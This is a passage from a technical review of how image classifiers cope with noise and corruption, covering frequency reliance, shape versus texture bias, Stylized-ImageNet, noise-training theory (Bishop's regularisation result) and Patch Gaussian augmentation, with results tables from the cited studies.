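Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues had more success by putting a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18 (*Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, 2023). On CIFAR-10, a moderate blur made the network about as robust to the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C as networks from more elaborate methods, but too much blur made it less robust again. A moderate blur also worked best on ImageNet, although a network's reliance on low frequencies predicted its robustness less well there. Li and colleagues suggest that some robust features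 of larger images are not low-frequency.

One study measured reliance on fine detail using hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another from a different category. The researchers moved the cutoff between low and high frequencies until the network was equally likely to choose either category. For a standard network on greyscale CIFAR-10, this balance point was 0.53 of the highest frequency. For a network trained to process pictures more like a mouse's visual cortex, it was 0.37, so that network needed less of the coarse picture to choose its category. That network was also more robust, and improved most on noise.

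All the robust CIFAR-10 networks that Li and colleagues tested were biased towards low frequencies in this way. But most were also trained differently from standard networks, so the pattern alone doesn't show that this bias made them robust. The blur experiment is better evidence of cause, at least for small images.

### Does noise training work by shifting networks to coarse patterns?

If noise-trained networks had simply learned to ignore fine detail, they should cope well when it is missing. Krishnamachari and colleagues tested this with a network trained on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. They compared it with a standard network and with one trained under a penalty for reacting to fine detail. The penalty added an extra term to the training loss:

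total loss = usual loss + λ · (share of the network's sensitivity above the low frequencies)

λ sets the weight of the extra term. The table gives the accuracy of these networks, all ResNet-50s, on complete pictures and on pictures without waves above a cutoff frequency. The ImageNet results are for 25 categories.

| Network | CIFAR-10, complete | CIFAR-10, up to 7 cycles | ImageNet, complete | ImageNet, up to 20 cycles |
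|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 24.9% | 84.6% | 54.2% |
| Noise-trained | 94.5% | 32.4% | 84.8% | 36.7% |
| Penalised for using fine detail | 87.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 67.8% |

The noise-trained network recognised filtered pictures only slightly better than the standard one on CIFAR-10, and did 17 points worse on ImageNet. Its sensitivity had shifted only a little towards low frequencies. By contrast, the penalty made networks rely on coarse patterns, and on ImageNet it hardly affected accuracy on complete pictures.

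A cutoff of 20 cycles removes the whole human channel, so people might also struggle with the filtered ImageNet pictures. Yin and colleagues trained a network on much stronger noise, and it did slightly better than a standard one on blurred pictures, so the effect of noise training on the use of fine detail may depend on the strength of the noise. But the results on filtered pictures make it unlikely that noise-trained networks are robust only because they ignore fine detail.

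### Gains in noise, losses in fog

Frequency better predicts how noise training affects accuracy on other kinds of corruption. Yin and colleagues calculated the share of each corruption's power that lies at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, networks that were trained on noise, trained on designed perturbations, or placed behind a low-pass filter generally gained most on the corruptions with the highest share. They lost accuracy on fog and reduced contrast, which mainly change low frequencies. Noise training raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 92%, but lowered it from 90% to 72% on fog and from 82% to 57% on reduced contrast.

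This suggested training networks on low-frequency noise to protect them against fog. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average spectrum as the fog in their benchmark and trained a network on it. The heat map showed that the network had become more robust to low-frequency waves, but it was less accurate than a standard network in the benchmark's fog at every severity. Its accuracy was 91%, compared with the standard network's 96%, in the lightest fog, and 46%, compared with 74%, in the thickest.

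A spectrum shows how strong each wave in an image is, but not how the waves line up. Fog and the noise made to imitate it can therefore have the same spectrum but look different, and a network that tolerates one may not tolerate the other. Yin and colleagues also suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs have most of their power at low frequencies.

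AutoAugment avoided most of these trade-offs. On CIFAR-10, it raised average accuracy over all corruptions from 77% to 86%, while noise training reached 83%. It improved accuracy in both noise and fog. The researchers had removed its brightness and contrast changes so that the network would not train on corruptions in the test. In Gaussian noise on ImageNet, however, its accuracy was still 12 points lower than that of noise training.

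### Steering networks to human frequencies

Recent experiments have tried to change which frequencies networks use and measured the effect. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) began with networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, which resisted designed perturbations better than standard networks. Those that relied more on the human channel of 28 to 56 cycles were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

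Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on that channel. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they kept the waves inside the channel intact and moved those outside it to random positions, so that only the channel carried useful information about the object. The networks came to rely on the channel more, but they became less resistant to designed perturbations than standard networks. Training networks to rely on the lowest frequencies improved their resistance modestly at most. Training them to rely on both the channel and the lowest frequencies also made them less resistant than standard networks.

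The near-perfect correlation therefore didn't reflect a simple cause. Shao and colleagues conclude that reliance on human frequencies is probably a by-product of learning to represent pictures as the brain does. They tested designed perturbations rather than random noise, so a narrower channel might still help with white noise, which has most of its power above 56 cycles. But their result is a reason to be cautious about the other correlations between frequency and robustness, including those of Subramanian and colleagues.

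Training on coarse patterns first has also had mixed effects. *FastDINOv2 (2025)* applies this idea to DINOv2, a network that learns from unlabelled pictures. Its heat map shows fewer errors than ordinary DINOv2's at low-to-middle frequencies, but more at middle-to-high ones. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision (2025)* imitates how infants' sight develops. Imitating only the gradual sharpening of vision raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.41, while imitating the development of contrast sensitivity had a much larger effect.

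Relying on particular frequencies can sometimes help a network. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found that both convolutional networks and transformers learn to rely on certain frequency patterns, which mostly correspond to textures. This reliance helped on unfamiliar pictures that kept the usual textures and hurt on renditions that did not.

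Models that answer questions about pictures also depend on a range of frequencies. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models (2025)* tested two sizes of one such model, InternVL3, by adding equally strong noise in different frequency bands. The noise did the most damage at the frequencies where the model was most sensitive to contrast. In *Same Answer, Different Representations (2026)*, removing either high or low frequencies could change a model's answer. In the examples examined closely, the model's preference for its original answer weakened gradually before the answer changed, so the answer did not depend on a single band.

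## Do networks fail in noise because they recognise texture instead of shape?

Blocking nearly all fine detail made a network only slightly more accurate in noise, so reliance on high frequencies can't be the whole problem. A related explanation is that networks recognise objects by texture, while people rely more on shape. If a network recognises a cat by its fur and a person by its outline, noise that hides the fur but leaves the outline visible will cause only the network to make a mistake.

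*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere. Fur fits this definition, and so does a photograph full of bottles, even though each bottle has its own shape. The paper defines shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its silhouette. Texture is therefore not the same as fine detail, because the bottles form a texture that repeats at a coarse scale, and a crisp outline is part of an object's shape but contains high spatial frequencies.

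### A cat with elephant skin

In an ordinary photograph, shape and texture indicate the same category, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the classifier used. Geirhos and colleagues separated the two cues with style transfer, which keeps the contours of one picture but replaces its surface patterns with those of another. A standard ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a cat "tabby cat" and a patch of elephant skin "Indian elephant". When the researchers filled the cat's outline with the elephant's skin, the network's top answer was "Indian elephant".

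They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 photographs of textures. All four networks in the experiment had classified the source photographs correctly. Ten people saw each cue-conflict image briefly and chose one of 16 everyday categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. Shape bias is then:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

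Shape bias counts only answers that match an image's shape or texture category, which can leave out many answers. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested a ResNet-50 that chose the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%. Its shape bias is 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%, which excludes the other 40% of its answers.

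Geirhos and colleagues found a shape bias of 95.9% in people, 42.9% in AlexNet, 31.2% in GoogLeNet, 22.1% in ResNet-50 and 17.2% in VGG-16. People still favoured shape when the researchers told them to ignore it and name the texture.

### Training on repainted photographs

Networks may favour texture because it is enough for the task. Brendel and Bethge tested this with BagNets, networks that combine evidence from small patches but ignore how the patches fit together. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet still had the right ImageNet category among its top five answers 70% of the time.

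They then built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer repaints each photograph to look like a randomly chosen painting. The painting is unrelated to the photograph's category, so texture no longer helps identify it. When trained and tested on these pictures, the same BagNet design reached only 10% accuracy, while a ResNet-50 reached 79%. The ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

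The researchers also measured the effect on noisy pictures. The table gives errors on ImageNet-C as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better. The noise column averages the results for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

| Training pictures for ResNet-50 | Accuracy on clean ImageNet | Error in noise | Error in defocus blur | Error over all 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 81.3 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
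| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 72.2 | 88.8 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 67.0 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | 76.7% | 76.8 | 71.7 | 73.8 |

The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet made more errors than the standard one on clean pictures but fewer on noisy ones, although it had not trained on noise. This is the best evidence for the texture explanation.

Other figures in the table fit the texture explanation less well. Blur removes fine textures and keeps broad shapes, so a network that goes by shape should cope well with it. But the network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet did much worse on blurred images than the standard one. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that it relied on sharp edges, and that the paintings had added too much fine detail. The network trained on both sets did best in noise, although half of its training pictures had their natural textures.

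### The argument, step by step

The texture explanation of failure in noise is that standard networks recognise objects by texture, and noise damages texture more than shape. If both claims are true, networks with more shape bias should lose less accuracy in noise.

Geirhos and colleagues do not support the claim about noise with a measurement. They argue that noise, rain and snow easily distort local textures, while an object's shape stays relatively stable. This is plausible for white noise and fine textures, because an observer can average over the many pixels along a long outline. It is less clear for coarse textures, such as the wall of bottles, or for small contours, such as the edge of an eye.

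Noise may also mislead a network by adding a texture. White noise has the same statistics everywhere, so it fits the definition of texture given above. Hermann and colleagues treated noise as a texture in one of their datasets, where the "shape" of an ImageNet-C picture was its object and the "texture" was its type of corruption. A network that relies on texture may classify the noise instead of the object, which would fit the finding that standard networks give the same answer to almost every very noisy picture.

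### Where the preference for texture comes from

Convolutional networks seem able to learn shape well, so it may be possible to reduce their texture bias. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, and the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Replacing convolution with attention in a ResNet-50 hardly changed its shape bias, which was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% without.

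Training pictures mattered much more. In standard training, the network sees a random crop of each photograph, which can be as little as 8% of its area. Such a crop often cuts off an object's outline but keeps its texture. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They also tried keeping the random crops and altering half of the training pictures. Blur raised shape bias to 25.2%, colour distortion to 25.8% and Gaussian noise to 30.7%. With all three alterations, larger crops and longer training, shape bias reached 62.2%, but accuracy on clean ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

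Noise had the largest effect of any single alteration, so learning to cope with noise might make a network favour shape, rather than the other way round.

Hermann and colleagues also found that networks hold more information about shape than their answers suggest. They froze an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, then trained a simple classifier to name the shape category of cue-conflict images from the activity in AlexNet's convolutional layers. The classifier was right 77.9% of the time, while AlexNet itself gave the shape category for only 19.3% of the images. Another classifier, trained to name the texture, was right 65.6% of the time. Shape became harder to extract in AlexNet's last layers, which turn the features into an answer.

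Standard networks therefore do favour texture in the cue-conflict test, but mostly because of the pictures they learn from.

### Does more shape bias make a network robust?

The early laboratory tests give some reason to doubt that reliance on texture explains the failures. In uniform noise of width 0.1, VGG-16 was the most accurate of the three networks, followed by GoogLeNet and then AlexNet. Their order in shape bias is the reverse, with AlexNet the highest and VGG-16 the lowest. A comparison of three networks that also differ in overall ability can't settle the question, but shape bias clearly wasn't the main reason one did better than another.

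In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated shape bias from the other effects of repainting. They trained copies of a ResNet-18 to recognise 20 ImageNet categories from different versions of the pictures. One version was an edge map, a black-and-white drawing of the contours, which contains shape but almost no texture. All the copies also trained on ordinary photographs and got about 87% of clean pictures right. The table gives their answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the resulting shape bias, and their average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

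| Special training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

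Training with edge maps more than tripled the network's shape bias but made it slightly less accurate on corrupted pictures. Blending repainted edge maps with photographs gave the highest accuracy, but that network gave fewer shape answers than any other specially trained network. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that repainting helps because it adds variety to the training pictures while keeping them close to natural ones, and that shape bias is a by-product. Repainting photographs in the style of other photographs worked nearly as well as using paintings.

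One part of their case depends on how they measured shape bias. When they counted shape answers, the network trained on edge maps had more shape bias than the one trained on repainted photographs, but by the usual ratio it had less. By either measure it had far more shape bias than the standard network, yet its average accuracy was no higher.

The average also combines gains and losses. In speckle noise, the network trained on edge maps was right 67.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the standard network, but it lost accuracy on frost and pixelation. Learning from contours may therefore help a little with noise in particular, but repainting probably helps networks mainly in some other way.

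Mummadi and colleagues then froze the standard network's filters and retrained only the two numbers that normalisation uses to rescale each feature. Retraining them on speckle noise raised accuracy in speckle noise from 61.3% to 82.7%. After retraining on repainted photographs, the network gave the shape answer for 130 of 400 cue-conflict images, up from 63. The standard network had evidently learned features that work in noise, and others that respond to shape, but gave them too little weight. This agrees with what Hermann and colleagues found in AlexNet.

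Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, found another case in which higher shape bias did not come with greater robustness. They compared five ResNet-50s that had trained on designed perturbations to different degrees. Networks with more of this training had a higher shape bias but lost more accuracy on randomly degraded pictures.

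They also found evidence that shape bias and accuracy in noise can have a common cause. Networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from altered copies of unlabelled pictures, did unusually well in uniform noise. Networks trained with labels on pictures altered in the same way did equally well, so the alterations made the difference. These were random crops, colour distortion and blur, with no added noise. According to Hermann and colleagues, the same alterations raised the shape bias of a network trained with labels from 21.9% to 40.4%. Altering training pictures can thus improve both shape bias and accuracy in noise, even if neither causes the other.

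### Texture or local shape?

All these measurements of shape bias use the cue-conflict test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test measures which cue determines a network's answer when shape and texture conflict, not how much the network relies on that cue in ordinary pictures. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue in a conflict even if it depends more on the other one the rest of the time.

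They also object to how Geirhos and colleagues made the images. Style transfer copies colours and bits of contour along with the texture. It covers the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the shape does. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have prompted them to look for shapes.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

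Twenty people and a range of networks sorted 800 photographs into 16 categories. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and answered by clicking on written names. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
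| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures and captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost 72% of its accuracy when pieces of the image were shuffled to disrupt local shape, but only about 20% when texture was weakened. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that relied only on fine texture should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training greatly reduces this dependence.

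The comparison between cues is less certain than these figures suggest, because the alterations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered accuracy more. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, which could cause errors in a network that had not been trained on such pictures. When texture was weakened, the network with basic training still lost about ten times as much accuracy as people did, so it depended on texture more than they did.

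The disagreement is partly about words. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, even though a network could recognise the bottles from the neck of a single one. Burgert and colleagues would call that neck a local shape. Both groups agree that standard networks rely heavily on small parts of the picture and use the arrangement of those parts less than people do.

This narrower claim may be enough to explain why networks fail in noise. A small contour covers fewer pixels than a whole outline, so a network has less to average over, and noise could hide local shapes as well as textures. This is an inference, because Burgert and colleagues' main experiments did not include added noise.

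What a network relies on also depends on its task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures depended more on texture, and those trained on medical pictures more on colour. In *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2021) trained some networks to tell pigs from hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions, and others to tell pigs from cats, dogs and lions. Smoothing away the pig's hair did more harm when the other animals were hairless. In a separate test on 100 ImageNet categories, texture and the arrangement of parts mattered more than colour and edges, which only partly agrees with the later results of Burgert and colleagues.

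### Faults in both kinds of test

Other experiments support the objection about backgrounds. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the cue-conflict test with the texture removed from the background. This change alone raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did in the original test. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues also found that networks' texture bias was weaker on images of silhouettes filled with texture on a white background.

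Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both approaches in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They say that Burgert and colleagues don't fully account for low-level texture cues and still depend on ratios, but they mainly criticise the original test. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, they named the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither cue. People often disagreed about the textures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures.

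The ratio can also mislead, since shape bias can rise simply because a network has become worse at recognising texture. A network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues therefore built separate sets of shape and texture pictures and scored each cue on its own. Convolutional networks named the right category for 46% of the shape pictures and 63% of the texture pictures. The two sets contain different categories, so the figures don't show which cue the networks prefer, but they show that the networks can use both.

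Some researchers have changed how they describe their results. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports networks with a nearly human shape bias. Citing Burgert and colleagues, it describes this as a shift in preference rather than proof that the networks rely less on texture.

### Classifiers that learn by removing noise

The highest shape biases come from models that learned to generate pictures. Diffusion models, such as Google's Imagen and the open model Stable Diffusion, learn by removing noise from pictures, guided by a text description. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, turned them into classifiers. They add noise to the test picture, then have the model reconstruct it once for each category, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The answer is the category y whose reconstructions come closest to the original, which means the smallest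 average of:

wₜ · ‖x − x̃(xₜ, y)‖²

Here x is the original picture, xₜ is a copy with noise of strength t, and x̃ is the model's reconstruction. The weight wₜ is largest for weak noise. Stable Diffusion compares compressed versions of the pictures instead of raw pixels.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that training with noise produced the high shape bias, because noise hides fine textures. As a control, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same kind of noise. The table gives shape bias and average accuracy over 17 tests with unusual pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes, rotated photographs and photographs with uniform noise.

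| Model | Shape bias | Average accuracy over 17 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% |
| ViT-L, a transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet | 42% | 73% |
| CLIP, one prompt per category | 80% | 55% |
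| CLIP, 80 prompts per category | 57% | 71% |

Adding noise during training nearly tripled ResNet-50's shape bias, which strengthens the case that learning to cope with noise can cause shape bias. The network's average accuracy hardly changed, but this average covers many kinds of picture and could hide an improvement on pictures with uniform noise. The often-quoted shape bias of 78% came from a network that also had noise added to its test pictures, and its average accuracy was well below that of the standard network.

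Noise removal can't be the only route to a high shape bias, because Parti, which builds a picture piece by piece much as a language model builds a sentence, reached 92% without it. The three generators also differ from ResNet-50 in size, training data and use of language, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also reports that generative models lean much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found generative classifiers more accurate than ordinary ones on five sets of unfamiliar data, and suggests that they may learn features that stay more reliable when conditions change.

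Training with language also seems to move networks towards shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift in networks trained with guidance from text. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, also came closest to people in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues.

But CLIP's shape bias depends heavily on how the categories are described. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the description that fits it best. With one description for each category, its shape bias was 80%. With 80 differently worded descriptions for each, its shape bias fell to 57%, while its average accuracy over the 17 tests rose from 55% to 71%.

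## Does training with noise close the gap?

The most direct way to make a network handle noise better is to train it on noisy images. The usual method is to add random values to the pixels of a labelled photograph and train the network to give the original label. The noise is different each time the photograph is used. Because the noise doesn't change what the photograph shows, no new labelling is needed.

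Ordinary training looks for weights that make the network's average loss small. Noise training averages the loss over the noise e as well as over the pictures x:

average over x and e of: loss(network's answer to clip(x + e), correct label)

Researchers who train a network with noise have to choose the kind of noise, its strength and how many pictures to leave clean. They also have to choose whether to start from random weights or fine-tune a network already trained on ordinary photographs. Published results differ sharply, probably in large part because of these choices.

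### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that weak noise has the same effect as a penalty for reacting to small changes in the input. The derivation is easiest to follow for a network with one input x, one output y and a target t. Let the noise e have mean 0 and variance σ². For small e, the noisy output is approximately:

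y(x + e) ≈ y + e·y′ + ½e²·y″

Here y′ is the slope of the output at x, and y″ is its curvature. To get the expected loss, we subtract t, square the result and average over the noise. Terms that contain a single e average to zero, which leaves:

average of (y(x + e) − t)² ≈ (y − t)² + σ²·(y′)² + σ²·(y − t)·y″

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The last term is awkward because it can be negative, but Bishop showed that it nearly vanishes once training has found the best solution. With squared error, the best output for an input is the average of its possible targets, so y − t averages out to almost zero. With many inputs, the result is:

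loss with noise ≈ clean loss + σ² · Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)²

The sum runs over all the pixels, and ∂y/∂xᵢ is how fast the output changes with pixel i.

Because the penalty squares the slopes, it favours networks that average over many pixels. Suppose 100 neighbouring pixels have the same brightness and the network has to measure it. It could read one pixel with a weight of 1, or all 100 with a weight of 0.01 each. On a clean picture the two methods give the same output. But the sum of squared slopes is 1 for the first and 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 for the second, so at σ = 0.2 the penalties are 0.04 and 0.0004. Training with noise therefore strongly favours averaging, while training on clean pictures favours neither method. This fits the earlier finding that white noise disturbs the later layers of a noise-trained network less than the early ones.

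The formula is exact for a linear model with squared error. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) describes it as well known that adding noise to the inputs is equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. The penalty is σ²‖w‖², the square of the typical amount by which noise shifts a linear classifier's score.

Image classifiers usually train with a different loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the network gives to the right answer. Bishop derived the penalty for this case too. For a yes-or-no question, let a be the network's score and p the probability it computes from that score. The penalty is then:

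½σ² · p(1 − p) · Σᵢ (∂a/∂xᵢ)²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network's predicted probability is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so training penalizes the same sensitivity about 25 times as heavily in the first case.

The derivation assumes weak noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach the best solution, but the noise used in training on photographs is often strong. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a picture of 224 by 224 pixels a distance of about 194, while the nearest input that the network misclassifies may be only 0.2 away. The slope at the clean picture is a poor guide to the network's behavior that far away. For example, if a rectified unit's clean input is one standard deviation of the noise below zero, its slope is zero and the formula gives no penalty, yet the noise switches the unit on 16% of the time. Strong noise also causes clipping, which the derivation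 ignores. The formula explains why noise training encourages pooling, but it can't predict how much strong noise will help or whether the benefit extends to other kinds of noise.

### Results on the trained noise

In their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of several distortions. The networks started from random weights and learned the 16 everyday categories from about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures. For uniform noise, the training pictures had the same eight noise widths as the test, from 0 to 0.9. Each network clearly outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on. With uniform noise training, the network also no longer gave the same answer to nearly every picture. Even where strong noise made it inaccurate, it spread its answers over the categories about as evenly as people did.

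A network with a standard design can therefore learn to recognise objects in heavy noise. But Jang and colleagues point out that this study used the same object images for training and testing, so the networks may have been less accurate on new photographs.

Jang and colleagues avoided that problem by testing on 800 photographs that were new to the network. They took a VGG-19 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on 20,800 greyscale pictures from their 16 categories. They first gave every training picture the same SSNR (the picture's share of the mix of picture and noise). Networks trained at a lower SSNR recognised objects through more noise but got worse at clean pictures. Mixing clean and noisy pictures during training avoided this loss. The best results came from noisy pictures with an SSNR of 0.2. At 0.1 the task was too difficult for the networks to learn as well.

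They then trained a VGG-19 on a mix of clean pictures and pictures with white or correlated noise, at SSNRs from 0.2 to 0.99. Its recognition threshold was lower than that of all 20 people and all eight standard networks in both kinds of noise. The network now did better in white noise than in correlated noise, as people do. AlexNet and ResNet-152 improved similarly, and a VGG-19 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories also learned to recognise objects in noise.

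A network can do better than people on noise it has trained on. The comparison favours the network, since it had gone through its noisy training set 20 times, and people also improved with practice in Jang and Tong's 2025 experiments. The ideal-observer experiments also suggest that people leave much of the information in a noisy picture unused, so a network could do better by using more of it.

### Noise in part of the picture

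Adding noise to whole training pictures can lower accuracy on clean ones. Lopes, Yin and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) by combining the noise with Cutout, which covers a random square of each training picture with a uniform colour. Cutout tends to raise accuracy on clean pictures but does little for robustness.

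The Patch Gaussian method picks a random square in each training picture, draws a noise strength σ between 0 and some maximum, and adds Gaussian noise only inside the square. If the square covers the whole picture, this is ordinary noise training. If the noise is very strong, it wipes out the square's contents, much as Cutout does. The best settings were squares 25 pixels wide for CIFAR-10 and up to 250 pixels wide for ImageNet, with σ up to 1.

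The table gives results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The errors are percentages of the standard network's error on corrupted pictures, so lower is better. The ImageNet columns cover 12 of the 15 corruptions and use images without the light compression of the original files.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, error on all corruptions | CIFAR-10, error without noise corruptions | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, error on all corruptions | ImageNet, error without noise corruptions |
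|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 100 | 100 | 76.4% | 100 | 100 |
| Cutout | 97.0% | 100 | 95 | 76.2% | 101 | 101 |
| Noise on the whole picture | 94.1% | 89 | 100 | 75.6% | 90 | 99 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 80 | 86 | 76.0% | 87 | 97 |

On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted pictures. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 lost a little clean accuracy, but the larger ResNet-200 did not. Most of ResNet-50's robustness gain was against noise, and its error on the other corruptions fell by only 3%.

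Patch Gaussian leaves part of most pictures clean, so fine detail there can still help the network learn the category. Lopes and colleagues tested this by showing networks only the high spatial frequencies of each picture, which carry the fine detail. The network trained with Patch Gaussian did as well as the standard one, while the network trained with noise on whole pictures did worse. So a network can become more robust to noise without losing its ability to use fine detail.

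The method also helped a network that finds and labels several objects in a scene. Noise with σ = 0.25 lowered the standard detector's score from 33.2 to 11.6. Both forms of noise training raised the score on noisy pictures to 26.1. But on clean pictures, whole-picture noise lowered the score to 29.3, while Patch Gaussian raised it to 34.2.

### Does the benefit extend to other noise?

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows in advance exactly what noise a network will encounter. Geirhos and colleagues found that their specialised networks performed poorly on distortions they had not been trained on. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, even though the two look much alike to people.

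The researchers also trained networks on many kinds of images at once, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. These networks did well on everything they had trained on, but scored only 11 to 14% on the omitted noise. Guessing would score 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%. The researchers concluded that training on distortions may not be enough, since a network could encounter an unlimited number of them.

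Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half the pictures in each batch. The strength of the noise mattered a lot, and σ = 0.5 worked best. Accuracy on clean pictures fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C for this network and two others. One was trained on Gaussian noise at the benchmark's five strengths, and the other on speckle noise, which varies with pixel brightness.

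| Test pictures | Standard | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian noise, five strengths | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% | 67% | 55% |
| Impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise | 24% | 57% | 64% | 49% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% | 43% | 43% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% | 34% | 34% |
| All 12 corruptions other than noise | 42% | 47% | 45% | 45% |

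Training on Gaussian noise more than doubled accuracy on images with salt-and-pepper noise. It also helped with several corruptions other than noise, though not with fog. Training at the benchmark's five noise strengths gave the best results on noisy images but helped less with other corruptions than training at a single strong level.

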